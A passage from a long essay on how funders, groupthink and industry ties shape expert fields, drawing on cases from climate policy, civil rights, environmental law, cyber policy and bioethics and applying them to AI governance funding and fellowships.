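Some evidence at the time suggested that the plan was in trouble. In Grist's *Harvard professor has it right*, an organiser who had worked in church basements recalled that ordinary people couldn't follow the bill or see what they would gain from it. But that is also a memory from after the defeat, and the organiser preferred a rival policy, cap-and-dividend, which would pay the money from permits to the public.

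Environmentalists were also less united than "consensus" suggests. The Sierra Club never accepted the business-friendly approach (Nonprofit Quarterly), and other advocates wanted a carbon tax. The agreement was strongest among the people who were negotiating with one another. They may have been right that a carbon price would cut emissions but wrong about how to get one through Congress. Groupthink more plausibly explains their belief about Congress, because they mostly heard about Republican politics from business allies who also wanted a deal. Even a better political strategy might not have been enough. One writer argued that any bill mild enough to pass would have done too little about the climate (Grist's *Beyond baby steps*).

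The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet had started a similar argument two years earlier with his report *Climate Shift* (2011), which questioned the usual explanation that opponents had simply outspent environmentalists. According to a press release, *In cap and trade fight, environmentalists had spending edge over opponents* (2011), he suggested that the campaign for cap-and-trade "may have been the best financed political cause in history". Robert Brulle, a social scientist whom Nisbet had asked to review the figures, withdrew his name and then helped with a reanalysis for Grist's *Opponents of climate bill far outspent environmentalists* (2011), which put opponents' lobbying spending in 2009 at eight times that of environmentalists.

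Pielke (2011), who defended Nisbet, noted that the leading foundations had largely backed one shared strategy. Nisbet later argued that funders had drawn otherwise separate advocates and experts towards the same approach (Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Philanthropy and the Four Billion (Dollars, That Is)*). That could be true whichever side spent more in total.

### Does AI governance have the same problem?

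AI governance has most of the conditions that can lead experts to think alike. Many prominent AI safety researchers credit one writer with drawing them in, thousands of newcomers have taken BlueDot's courses, and the leading fellowships have few places. Much of the early field also grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

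EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, had helped to pay for the bioethics survey. Pierson posted the results on one of the movement's forums, under the title *Survey: bioethicists’ views on bioethical issues*. One commenter said that much of bioethics served to "launder conventional intuitions" as expert opinion. Another thought it contradictory that most bioethicists accepted abortion while 78% thought it wrong to choose between embryos for traits such as eye colour. This commenter suspected that they had adopted their political tribe's view of abortion and found reasons for it later.

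Other members disagreed. One replied that the two answers could be consistent, because abortion involves a pregnant woman's control over her own body and choosing an embryo in a laboratory does not. Another said the comments were shockingly dismissive and made them "more worried about groupthink" among effective altruists, though they later regretted the tone of that remark. This member argued that people should become at least a little less sure of themselves when a group with years of relevant experience disagrees with them.

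A few comments can't establish what a whole movement believes, let alone what people in AI governance believe. But the thread shows how easily people take disagreement itself as a sign of the other side's groupthink. Members also criticise each other openly in it, which is evidence that dissent isn't strongly penalised, at least on that forum.

People who work on AI risk also disagree about important matters. Michael Dickens, for example, questioned whether Horizon helps at all, and Holly Elmore questioned whether supplying staff to Anthropic does. That is a basic disagreement for a field that sends many of its recruits to AI companies. However, both critics already took the danger of advanced AI seriously. People can argue fiercely about strategy without ever questioning the assumption that brought them together, much as two bioethicists can reach opposite conclusions from the same four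 principles. The groups in AI governance that work on discrimination, surveillance or workers' rights are more likely to question that assumption, but they tend to have different funders and enter the field by different routes.

The fellowships could find out how much of their fellows' agreement comes from selection. GovAI, for instance, could ask applicants a few questions about AI risk and policy, hide the answers from the people who choose the fellows, and ask both accepted and rejected applicants the same questions a year later. If 60% of all applicants held some view when they applied but 85% of those accepted did, selection would be producing the agreement. If accepted and rejected applicants started out with similar views and only the fellows' views changed, something about the fellowship would have changed their minds.

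That could come from good teaching or social pressure. To tell them apart, GovAI could ask half the fellows to answer anonymously and the other half to sign their names. If the signed answers were much closer to the majority view, some fellows would be hiding what they think.

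## How much do funders shape a new field?

Funders have the most influence in a field's first years, when its members have few other ways to pay for their work. A donor chooses which groups get started and can attach conditions to its grants. Experts may also move towards subjects they think a donor will pay for, even if nobody asks them to. A very large donor can discourage smaller ones, who assume the field no longer needs them. If the large donor then loses interest, groups across the field can be left short of money.

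Funders can shape a field without bad intentions. The foundations that paid for the first bioethics centres gave theologians and philosophers time for work that hardly anyone else would fund. But a donor's effect is hard to measure, because people who accept a grant rarely know what they would have done without it. They also have good reason not to complain in public if they hope for another grant. Some of the best evidence comes from private letters, which historians often see only decades later.

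### How the NAACP turned to schools

The political scientist Megan Ming Francis used such letters to study the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019). She calls what happened to it "movement capture", in which private funders use their money to influence a civil rights group's decisions. She adapted the idea from economists' work on how companies gain influence over their regulators.

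In its early years the NAACP concentrated on lynching and mob violence. It organised mass demonstrations, lobbied for a federal anti-lynching law and in 1923 won a Supreme Court case for Black defendants in Arkansas. The Garland Fund, a small left-wing foundation, gave it $2,500 and then $865.50 to publicise the anti-lynching bill. But the fund's directors were more interested in labour and education.

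In May 1929 the fund's directors stopped taking applications and decided to design projects themselves. One of their committees proposed a campaign for Black Americans' legal rights costing about $300,000. The smallest item in the budget was $10,000 for work on lynching. The final plan, in 1930, dropped the campaign against racial violence and offered the NAACP $100,000 for lawsuits over education, segregated railway cars, jury discrimination and housing segregation. Walter White of the NAACP had drafted a version along the lines suggested by the fund's treasurer, Morris Ernst, and told Ernst that he had "no pride of authorship" in it.

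Francis also read the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often members discussed each issue. The board discussed racial violence most every year until 1931, after which discussion of education rose sharply. The timing fits her argument, but a board that has just accepted a large grant for school cases has to discuss them, whatever its members preferred. The letters are better evidence, because they show White and his colleague James Weldon Johnson trying to work out what Ernst wanted. Johnson was the only Black member of the fund's board. In 1924 he had given it five recommendations, with the campaign against lynching first and fairer school funding last. The fund therefore seems to have enlarged an existing but minor interest of the NAACP's.

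The school campaign eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, so a funder can redirect a movement and still help it win something important. Francis objects that the NAACP's leaders had to put aside the campaign against racial violence, which they thought was the most promising route to equality. She does not argue that it would have achieved more than the school campaign did.

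She expects funders to have the most power over organisations that are young or short of money, particularly when few other donors are interested. By 1925 the NAACP was badly underfunded and had no prospect of another large donor for its work on lynching. Many groups in a new policy field start in a similar position.

### Ford's conditions for environmental lawyers

The Ford Foundation paid for most of the early environmental law groups, and it didn't need to spend much. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, says that a $410,000 grant launched the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which had received $2.6 million from Ford by 1977. Between 1971 and 1977, the Environmental Defense Fund received $994,000 and the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund $603,000. A public interest law centre in southern California received $1.6 million. The four groups together received about $5.8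 million.

Accounts differ on how hard Ford pushed NRDC's New York lawyers and Yale law students to join forces. SNAC calls it a recommendation, while Sabin's *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order*, which draws on Ford's archives, describes a "forced merger". The difference may not have mattered much to the students, who had no comparable donor to turn to if they refused.

Ford was just as demanding with the Center for Law and Social Policy. It tried and failed to merge the centre with a national legal aid association. It then delayed a grant for more than a year, until the centre had added establishment lawyers to its board and proved itself with money from smaller foundations. It also pressed Bruce Terris, a founder, to give up his post as chairman of Washington's Democratic committee or leave the centre. Terris left for private practice in 1970, before the first Ford grant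 arrived.

The lawyer Victor Yannacone complained that his colleagues at the Environmental Defense Fund had forced him out to satisfy the Ford Foundation, although they also had other disagreements with him. Notes from a 1969 meeting at Ford show that its staff distrusted him as someone who "could not be advised, guided or controlled".

Ford also set up an advisory committee of four senior lawyers, who assessed each group's board and the internal committee that oversaw its litigation. This gave Ford influence over who chose the lawsuits, which is less direct than approving each case. Hershkoff and Hollander (2000), in *Rights into Action*, a history Ford published, say that Ford left decisions about particular cases to the civil rights groups it supported. Even so, Ford supervised the environmental groups fairly closely. As late as 1977, its staff warned public interest law firms that their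 out-of-town trustees were not active enough.

### Why was Ford so cautious?

Ford was itself under political pressure. In 1967 it had given $475,000 to the Cleveland branch of the Congress of Racial Equality, partly to register voters in Black neighbourhoods. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the grant caused a public outcry that helped bring Ford's president, McGeorge Bundy, before Congress in 1969. Members also questioned him about grants to former aides of Senator Robert Kennedy. Two months later Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee responsible for tax law, wrote to Bundy twice about Ford's reported plan to fund environmental lawsuits.

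In 1970 the tax authorities refused to treat NRDC's lawsuits as charitable work and threatened the tax status of every public interest law group that relied on foundations. They gave way that November, after objections from several of President Nixon's appointees and from Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader. Respectable trustees probably helped the law groups survive the dispute. A Ford Foundation official later said that the four senior lawyers had helped to "tranquilize the doubters". The foundation was therefore partly passing on to its grantees the pressure it felt from Congress.

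Some activists thought foundation money wasn't worth the conditions attached to it. Marian Wright Edelman, who ran a law group that monitored federal programmes for poor people, called the boards that foundations wanted "a front". She said she wouldn't ask Ford for money because she didn't want its conditions, and she looked for many smaller donors so that losing one wouldn't cripple her group.

Ford's conditions don't seem to have made the environmental lawyers timid. Their lawsuits delayed the Alaska oil pipeline, defeated a Disney resort in the Sierra Nevada and stopped many highways. The conditions more likely affected who did the work and whose problems they noticed. As early as 1970, Edgar and Jean Cahn criticised public interest law, particularly on the environment, as elitist and unaccountable. Prominent lawyers on a group's board could help protect it from Congress, but they were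 less likely to live near a polluting factory.

Ford made similar choices in civil rights. Between 1965 and 1970, its grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% to 40% of its domestic programme spending, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. By far the largest went to the National Urban League and the NAACP, both long established and relatively moderate. Staff hoped to steer more militant groups towards "constructive action".

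### What happened when Ford left?

Ford began to withdraw from public interest law firms in 1979. The Heritage Foundation's *The Environmental Complex*, a conservative critique of the environmental movement, also gives that year. The reason is less certain. Franklin Thomas became Ford's president in 1979, when the recession of the 1970s had forced the foundation to cut its budget. Hershkoff and Hollander quote a former Ford director who said that under Thomas, public interest law became a way to help vulnerable groups and was no longer "an end in and of itself". The Ford Foundation's (2000) own account of its law grants likewise describes a renewed focus on the most severely disadvantaged Americans. These priorities would explain why a group that sued to protect rivers became less attractive to Ford than one that represented immigrants, although that is an inference from Ford's general policy.

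NRDC had begun recruiting members years earlier, and it grew without Ford. By 2005 its annual revenue was $80 million, and the Bridgespan Group (2007) reported that nearly 70% of its revenue came from individuals.

Lawyers who sued states over unequal school funding found it harder to replace Ford when it left their field at about the same time. Far fewer people will give money to change a school funding formula than to save a forest. One of the lawyers, John McDermott, told Education Week (1981) that the work cost $100,000 to $300,000 a year and that no other private source would provide that much. The field was still turning to Ford in the late 1980s, when a Ford grant helped the American Civil Liberties Union develop a new strategy for such cases.

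*Public interest law* (1976) describes how some lawyers expected foundations to be unreliable and so set up ordinary partnerships to serve consumer and conservation groups that could pay modest fees. The partnerships gave them more independence but not much income, because clients were slow to arrive and slow to pay.

### Hewlett's $163.6 million

The Hewlett Foundation's plan for cybersecurity was modest at first. In March 2014 its staff asked the board for $4 million a year for five years (Garcia, Steinbach and Kramer, 2014, *A Proposed Cyber Initiative*). They argued that government and industry were spending heavily on defences but hardly anyone was thinking about long-term policy. Think tanks received little money for cybersecurity, and most of it came from companies, which the staff thought skewed the research towards how government actions affected industry. A foundation could therefore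 make the field more independent.

Hewlett, a new donor to the field, would fund the new programme with money from its work on nuclear security, which was ending that year.

In November 2014 Hewlett gave $45 million to Berkeley, Stanford and MIT (Schaffhauser, 2014, *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford for Cyber Security Policy*). Each university received $15 million, nearly four times what the staff had proposed to spend on the whole field in a year. Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats* later reported a further commitment of $50 million over five years. By the time the programme closed at the end of 2023, its funding totalled $163.6 million, about eight times the original request. Most of this went on 344 grants, and $6.6 million went on contracts for other support.

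The Hewlett Foundation defined "cyber policy" broadly, to include privacy, surveillance, encryption and net neutrality. A privacy lawyer could apply for funding without changing subjects, but now had a reason to describe the work as cyber policy. Hewlett funded universities, think tanks with different politics, and training for journalists, rather than campaigns on particular laws. It hoped this would produce people who understood both technology and policy.

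### Did it work?

Hewlett hired the consultants Informing Change to assess how much its funding had shaped the field. Their *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) drew on documents, earlier studies, survey data and interviews with Hewlett's staff, its consultants, other funders and a sample of grantees. Most of these people had given, received or helped to spend the money, so they knew the work well but had reason to judge it favorably. The evaluators also had no similar field without a funder like Hewlett to use as a comparison.

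The findings were very favourable. Interviewees said Hewlett had helped create new academic programmes and think tanks, and had connected people who previously worked apart. Enrolment in cyber programmes had risen at the universities it funded, and journalists had learned to cover the subject better. One grantee said that without Hewlett they "wouldn't have started in the field", which is fairly direct evidence of influence over at least one organisation.

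Other universities had also started cyber programmes. They may have been copying the ones that Hewlett paid for or responding to the same hacks and headlines. The Hewlett Foundation's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* called the initiative "indispensable" but admitted that this was hard to prove. It concluded that the foundation had both created interest in the field and benefited from interest that was already growing.

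The evaluation also found that demand for graduates with expertise in cyber policy was still low. A foundation can pay for a professor and a degree course, but it can't easily get hundreds of employers to create jobs. Hewlett's students were free to work anywhere, but they had no job lined up. The government's CyberCorps scholarships instead tied each student to a government job, which worked well until agencies stopped hiring.

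### Did Hewlett put off other donors?

One of Hewlett's main aims in 2014 was to attract other donors. Garcia and colleagues told the board that Hewlett could not build the field alone, at least not on $4 million a year. Nine years later, the evaluators still described Hewlett as one of the field's few funders.

Some interviewees thought that Hewlett's large early grants had discouraged other foundations, which might have concluded that they weren't needed. They argued that Hewlett should have approached those foundations as partners from the beginning. This is plausible, but other donors might have stayed away anyway. According to the 2014 memo, potential donors had already told Hewlett's staff that the size and complexity of the subject daunted them. The evaluators also note that few foundations will risk funding work whose results are uncertain and hard to measure.

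When the Hewlett Foundation left the field, its grantees had few other funders to turn to. The evaluators expected the university programmes to last but were unsure whether the think tanks had enough money to survive. The foundation was more confident and predicted that what the field had built would "persist and thrive". It had planned its departure for years and paid for advice on fundraising, but such advice is little help to a think tank that has no other funders to approach.

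### The dispute over Horizon's fellows

In AI governance, the best-known argument about donors concerns the fellows paid by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen of them. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

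Critics told Politico that this network was drawing attention towards possible catastrophes and away from existing harms such as discrimination. They also worried that it favoured rules, such as licences for advanced AI, that would suit the leading companies. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. In 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, argued that Horizon had secured influence by placing fellows in key offices.

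Horizon denies having policy goals for the fellowship, and the host offices choose the fellows and direct their work. The Examiner's own count found fellows working for both parties in Congress. That is good evidence against party bias, but it doesn't answer the critics' main charge, because worry about advanced AI isn't confined to one party.

The payments and placements are well documented, but any influence on what the fellows wrote or advised is not. Critics point mainly to who paid and where the fellows worked, rather than to any instruction from Open Philanthropy about a bill. A congressional office can also ignore a fellow's advice.

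But a donor can have an effect without giving instructions. The Garland Fund's directors made their interests clear, and White wrote a plan to suit them. A Horizon fellow needs another job after a year or two, and many of the think tanks that might hire them also depend on Coefficient Giving. An ambitious fellow could easily decide to avoid anything that might annoy the donor, even if the donor would not have minded.

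Some people who worry about AI catastrophe have the opposite complaint. Michael Dickens, for example, doubted whether Horizon's fellows would use their positions to reduce that risk at all. If he is right, the donor has paid for a lot of general expertise but not much influence. Host offices could help settle this by publishing which AI bills each fellow worked on. They could also keep fellows away from decisions that would directly affect a donor's investments.

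### Who pays for AI governance?

Funding for AI governance is hard to total because it comes from foundations, governments and companies, which report it in different ways. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in late 2024 that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation through Open Philanthropy. His estimate included technical research, so the share for governance alone could be higher or lower.

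Coefficient Giving also helps to decide which organisations exist, as Ford did, because it headhunts founders. Ford pushed law students into a merger, whereas Coefficient Giving says it adapts each project to the founder it chooses, which gives the founder more freedom.

Donors with other priorities have become more important. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, announced Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year programme covering subjects such as democracy, education and work. That is about three times what Hewlett spent on cyber policy over a period twice as long. The European AI & Society Fund supports social justice groups on a much smaller scale. Researchers who study automated welfare decisions therefore have more potential donors than they did a few years ago, though not necessarily the same donors as researchers who study AI catastrophe.

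Some organisations have had more than one large backer, which makes it easier to refuse a condition from one of them. CSET, the Georgetown think tank that studied the CyberCorps scholarships, started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, and Hewlett later chose it as one of the main think tanks in its cyber programme.

### What could Anthropic's founders add?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, filed to sell its shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). A listing would make it much easier for them to sell shares and give the money to charity.

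They have not pledged all of this to AI governance, and they may prefer to spend most of it on medicine or poverty. But even a small part could change the field. A gift of $1 billion would be about six times what Hewlett spent on cyber policy in ten years.

More donors would normally make experts more independent, but these donors own part of Anthropic, a company the experts are supposed to judge. Fortune reports that Anthropic's founders can give their shares away without losing their combined 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A think tank could receive money from people who still control Anthropic while advising Congress on regulating the company. If the think tank kept the donated shares, it would also lose money whenever a new rule hurt Anthropic's share price.

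Selling the shares at once would deal with the second problem. For the first, the founders could give the money to an independent foundation and have no say in its grants. Applicants would still know where the money came from, but they would not have to please the founders to get more of it.

### Ways to make experts more independent

Having more donors protects a group best when those donors want different things. Donors who share an outlook can keep a group funded if one of them leaves, but they will do little to help a researcher who disagrees with them all. The National Urban League received money from several foundations besides Ford, including three that the Rockefeller family had set up, and they all chose the same moderate organisation. Matthew Nisbet made a similar complaint about climate policy, arguing that the major foundations had drawn experts towards one approach.

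Unrestricted grants, which an organisation can spend as it likes, are another remedy. Grantees told Informing Change that Hewlett's flexible money let them respond to whatever seemed most urgent. One said it paid for new staff who didn't immediately have to raise money for their own work. Unrestricted grants remove many conditions, but the donor still chooses whom to fund, and grantees still need to please the donor when the grant runs out. A long grant with a year or two of notice before it ends would give people more confidence to publish something unwelcome.

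Small donations from the public worked well for NRDC. Ralph Nader's Public Citizen also chose to pay for its lawsuits with individual gifts and publication sales. AI governance groups would probably find it harder to raise money this way. A group that campaigns against a new data centre might recruit members, but a think tank that writes about testing standards is more like McDermott's school finance lawyers.

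Public money could pay for such work. *Funding the Cause* (2018), based on a national survey of public interest law organisations, found that they had shifted from foundation support towards government grants. But a new administration can cancel a grant, and experts who depend on an agency may hesitate to criticise it.

American legal aid lawyers found a source of income that depends less on anyone's approval. Lawyers often hold small sums for clients for a short time, and states began to pool these sums and use the interest to fund legal help for the poor. The Ford Foundation helped launch the scheme in 14 states. By 2000 the scheme operated in all 50 and had provided more than $1 billion since 1981. It was especially useful when the federal government cut its support for legal aid, though low interest rates later reduced the income. A small fee on AI companies could work in a similar way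 if a law fixed the amount and an independent body distributed the money, so that companies paid for expert scrutiny without choosing the experts.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and AI governance already has some. Open Philanthropy published many of its grants, which made it easier for journalists to trace the funding. But a list of grants leaves out a lot. The sums Ford paid to environmental lawyers are easy to find, whereas the pressure on Terris to give up his party post came to light through archives and interviews. A more useful disclosure would include any conditions on an organisation's staff, board or research topics, and any changes the donor asked for before agreeing to pay.

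## When do experts come to serve the industry they oversee?

Experts are most likely to serve an industry when it pays them, might be their next employer, or controls information they need. In a new field, all three can apply to the same person. The fullest public argument about such ties took place in American bioethics after 2000, when critics objected that drug companies were funding the people who judged the companies' conduct. Similar ties exist in environmental policy, cybersecurity and AI governance, but showing that a tie exists is much easier than showing that it changed anyone's advice.

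### What capture leaves behind

Payment is the easiest kind of influence to trace, because it leaves contracts, grant records and tax filings. If payment sways experts, those who take industry money should reach conclusions more favorable to industry than unpaid experts who look at the same facts. The paid experts may not notice the influence. BioEdge's *Should bioethicists accept industry funding?* mentions research finding that doctors who accept gifts from a drug company are more likely to prescribe its products, even if they don't believe the gifts influenced them.

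The influence of a hoped-for job is harder to detect, since no money has changed hands. One sign would be an official going easier on likely employers shortly before leaving. But ambition can also make officials tougher, because a lawyer who wins hard cases against companies becomes more valuable to the law firms that defend them. Ed deHaan and colleagues tested both ideas in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), using the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. The results were mostly consistent with ambition making lawyers tougher, though there was some evidence of leniency among those likely to join Washington firms that specialised in defending clients against the commission.

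Industry influence is hardest to detect when officials share the industry's outlook. An official who spends years talking to an industry's engineers may come to see the problem as they do, and one who relies on a company's figures may never learn what those figures leave out. Detecting this requires comparing the official's decisions with those of outsiders who had the same information, and a young field may have no such outsiders.

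Having worked in an industry does not by itself prove that an expert serves it, since a former employee may know which questions a company most wants to avoid. A decision that pleases the industry is not proof either, because it may have been the right decision. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match one group's preferences without that group having captured the regulator.

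### Drug-company money in bioethics

The best-known critic of company money in bioethics is Carl Elliott, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota who also has a medical degree. In *Pharma Buys a Conscience*, an article in *The American Prospect*, Elliott (2001) listed company gifts to some of the leading bioethics centres. SmithKline Beecham had given $1 million for a genetics programme at Stanford's centre. The foundation of another drug company, Aventis, had given the Midwest Bioethics Center $587,870 for a project on research integrity. The University of Pennsylvania's centre had nine corporate supporters, although its director, Arthur Caplan, advised doctors to refuse the drug industry's gifts.

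Companies also hired bioethicists as consultants, speakers and members of ethics boards. Their pay is hard to find out. According to an interview published by Mad in America, SmithKline Beecham and Eli Lilly paid outside members of their ethics boards, but nobody at either company would say how much. Ethics board members at Advanced Cell Technology, a biotechnology company, capped their own pay at about $250 a day, and most didn't even take that.

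Elliott gives an example from his own time on an institutional review board, a committee that approves experiments on people. The board considered trials, sponsored by drug companies, in which some patients with psychosis or severe depression would get a placebo for up to eight weeks. Elliott argued that ethical guidelines prohibited this because effective drugs already existed. Several of the other members were psychiatrists who ran such trials for companies, and others worked under psychiatrists who did. The board kept approving many of the trials over his objections, and the hospital eventually dissolved it and appointed new members.

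The board's members stood to lose by rejecting the trials, so no company needed to bribe them. They could see that the trials brought the hospital money, and some would have had to vote against their own research or their boss's. Elliott's account is one-sided because he was a party to the dispute. A psychiatrist with no company income might have voted the same way, since US drug regulators themselves asked for placebo trials before approving new psychiatric drugs.

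Companies that ran trials outside universities could use commercial review boards, which charged about $1,200 to review a trial plan. The lawyer Trudo Lemmens told Elliott that nothing stopped a company from looking for the most lenient board. Elliott acknowledged that there was no evidence that commercial boards did worse work than volunteer boards.

### Eli Lilly and the Prozac issue

In spring 2000 the *Hastings Center Report* published five articles on Prozac, the antidepressant made by Eli Lilly. Elliott helped put the issue together and wrote one of them. The harshest was by the psychiatrist David Healy, who argued that antidepressant manufacturers were selling psychiatric illnesses to sell drugs.

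Lilly then withdrew its annual gift of $25,000 to the Hastings Center, citing the special issue. Healy (2008), in *Academic Stalking and Brand Fascism*, quotes the company's complaint that the articles contained "biased and scientifically unfounded" information. He calls Lilly the center's biggest single funder at the time. Elliott says only that the gift was the center's largest annual corporate donation, which seems more likely given the amount.

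Some bioethicists found the episode reassuring, because the editors had published the articles without regard to the money. Others thought the editors should never have had to choose between the two. Elliott agreed with the second group, arguing that if enough editors face the same choice, the funders will eventually get their way. The *Hastings Center Report* was clearly not captured in 2000, but every other centre that took Lilly's money now knew it might lose that funding if it published an unwelcome article.

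Healy, one of the critics, had himself appeared as an expert witness against Lilly in lawsuits over suicides, and his article didn't mention it. The psychologist James Coyne complained to the journal, and he quotes the reply from the journal's new editor, Gregory Kaebnick, in *Lessons in Conflict of Interest*. Kaebnick said the journal had no official policy on conflicts of interest when it considered the article. He agreed that readers should have known about Healy's role and said the case had prompted the journal to write a policy, but he did not think the conflict would have disqualified the article. Coyne complained that the journal never told its readers any of this.

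Healy and Coyne each accused the other of hidden interests. Coyne pointed out that Healy had taken money from Pharmacia, which made a rival antidepressant. Healy replied that Coyne had consulted for Lilly and had links to a public relations agency that worked for it. Their quarrel had grown after a Toronto psychiatric centre withdrew a job offer to Healy in late 2000, following a lecture in which he again brought up the risk of suicide. The centre, which had received $1.5 million from Lilly, denied that the company was involved. Coyne reports that Healy accepted in a legal settlement that drug companies had played no part.

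Healy argues that companies rarely need to change an expert's mind, because they can look for experts who already agree with them and help spread those views. This argument doesn't depend on who was right about Prozac. Payments of this kind wouldn't change what any one expert believes, so their effect would be visible only in which experts had the time, the staff and the invitations to speak.

### Is disclosure enough?

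The usual remedy is to make experts reveal who pays them, but this was rare in bioethics in the early 2000s. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an American consumer group, checked the websites of 89 bioethics organisations and found a policy on outside funding and conflicts of interest on only one, that of the University of Pennsylvania centre with the nine corporate supporters. Only two of 53 bioethics journals had published rules requiring authors to disclose conflicts. Some organisations may have had policies they didn't post, but these would have been of little use to readers.

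In 2002, a task force set up by two American professional associations published guidelines in the *Hastings Center Report* that endorsed paid consulting for companies. According to the London Review of Books, eight of the ten authors had done this kind of work themselves but declined to say for which companies or for how much, even though the journal asked them to under its new policy.

Elliott thinks disclosure would not have solved much, partly because a reader who learns that an author took company money usually can't tell whether it was a hundred dollars or several hundred thousand. Thomas Donaldson, a business ethics professor, had compared ethicists to outside accountants, who are paid by the companies they audit but need to protect their reputation. Elliott answered that a second accountant can find out whether the first ignored false figures, but ethicists disagree so widely that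 nobody can tell whether one of them changed position honestly or for money.

Elliott's deeper objection is that disclosure can make the payments seem normal. If a police officer takes money to ignore a speeding driver and writes the ticket anyway, the officer has still taken a bribe. Elliott thinks that people in positions of public trust should have no financial interest in neglecting their duties, whether or not they disclose it. He went further in *Should Journals Publish Industry-Funded Bioethics Articles?* (*The Lancet*, 2005), arguing that journals should stop publishing ethics articles paid for by industry. He gave examples in which the authors had disclosed the funding, including an article on the ethics of stem-cell research that was paid for by Geron, a biotechnology company.

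### Money from elsewhere

The angriest reply to the *Lancet* article, Bioethics Today's *Pharma Owns Bioethics [and Other Fables]*, complained that Elliott listed who had paid for articles without examining what the articles said. Its unnamed writer, who had taken company money and was proud of the results, could not think of a case in which funding had changed a bioethicist's claims. One of Elliott's own examples counted against his argument, because a study paid for by Pfizer found that drug companies' gifts to doctors were widespread and unethical.

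That example counts against the view that company money always buys friendly conclusions. The money could still have an effect on average, since a company can tolerate an occasional critical article and may even gain credibility from it. Companies may also influence which subjects people study. *And now, ethics for sale?*, a press report from the time reposted by GMWatch, records the worry that corporate money could slowly change which questions bioethicists consider important. Nobody in the dispute compared a large set of company-funded articles with others on the same questions, so both sides relied mainly on examples.

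Other critics of Elliott argued that he was focusing on the wrong donors. In *Unethical Bioethicists?*, Caplan pointed to the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a Washington think tank that received most of its money from four conservative foundations and had close links to members of President Bush's bioethics council. He asked whether people funded this way should also have to disclose it publicly. It's a fair question, although Caplan had an obvious interest in moving attention away from companies. Non-political funders can also have a stake in what ethicists say. A reader of the blog Impact Ethics noted that health insurers save money when patients decline further treatment, and claimed that insurers were happy to sponsor ethicists who opposed futile care.

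*Industry Funding and Partiality in Bioethics* (MacDougall, 2013) argues that the case against industry funding depends on whether bioethicists should be impartial. Nobody objects to barring judges from taking money from one side, because everyone agrees that judges must be impartial. Some bioethicists think they should be impartial too, while others think they should take the side of the poor or the sick, as a public interest lawyer would. If taking sides is allowed, MacDougall saw no clear principle for excluding industry's side. He also doubted that people funded by governments and charities are any less self-interested, since many of them take cautious positions to protect their careers.

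Elliott answered in *On Pharma-Funded Ethicists* that conflict-of-interest rules are meant to stop financial interests from interfering with a person's duties, not to make anyone perfectly impartial. Elliott argued that even a bioethicist who is nothing like a judge has the duties of a scholar. The law professor Jocelyn Downie, commenting on MacDougall's essay, added that it matters whether people take a side because they believe in it or because they are paid to.

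MacDougall's argument works best for people who only write articles, because readers can ignore them or look for the other side. It is much weaker for members of a review board, whose vote decides whether an experiment on patients goes ahead. The board may never hear from the other side, and the patients didn't choose its members.

### What do ethicists disclose now?

Journals improved their rules for authors, partly because of another scandal. In December 2011 Glenn McGee, the editor of the *American Journal of Bioethics*, also became president for ethics at CellTex, a Houston company. *Editor's Move Sparks Backlash* (Cyranoski, 2012) described CellTex as involved in providing unproven stem-cell therapies. Critics said that McGee could not do both jobs. The Center for Health Journalism's *Second Editor Leaves Ethics Journal in Less Than a Year* reported that David Magnus defended him, saying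 that McGee had already decided to leave the journal and that some of its editorial board knew.

After a case of this kind, *Conflicts of interest policies for authors, peer reviewers, and editors* examined 63 bioethics journals. Of these, 57% had a policy for authors, 25% for peer reviewers, and 19% for editors. The share with a policy for authors was far higher than in CSPI's earlier survey, but the later study also counted policies that editors sent privately.

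Ethics journals still rarely disclose their editors' conflicts of interest. Faggion (2025), in *The disclosure of potential conflicts of interest among editors*, checked the websites of 82 leading ethics journals in late 2024, including some on business and the environment. Only two had any statement about their editors' conflicts, and both statements covered only the editor-in-chief. None used a standard form. An earlier study of dentistry journals found statements at 11 of 82. Ethics editors may have fewer conflicts than editors in surgery, where many board members take company payments, but without disclosure readers cannot check.

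For years, the Hastings Center accepted only unrestricted corporate gifts, so companies could not direct their money to a particular study. Its *Policy on Acceptance of Gifts and Grants from Corporations and Corporate Foundations*, adopted in September 2022, dropped that limit because some research "can only be done in partnership with industry". For example, a bioethicist who wants to understand how a company makes decisions needs access to that company.

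The Hastings Center promises to keep control of its research and publications, refuse anonymous corporate gifts, and name its funders in relevant publications. A committee reviews each proposed corporate gift and can require safeguards, such as combining money from several sources. Three of the committee's four members work for the center, which needs the income. The center's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* requires staff and board members to declare their outside interests every year to the center, but not to the public.

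### Consultants paid by developers

Environmental assessment has a problem much like that of the commercial review boards. A company that wants to build a pipeline or a mine often pays the consultants who assess the damage the project might do. The consultants know that other developers may be reluctant to hire a firm with a reputation for stopping projects.

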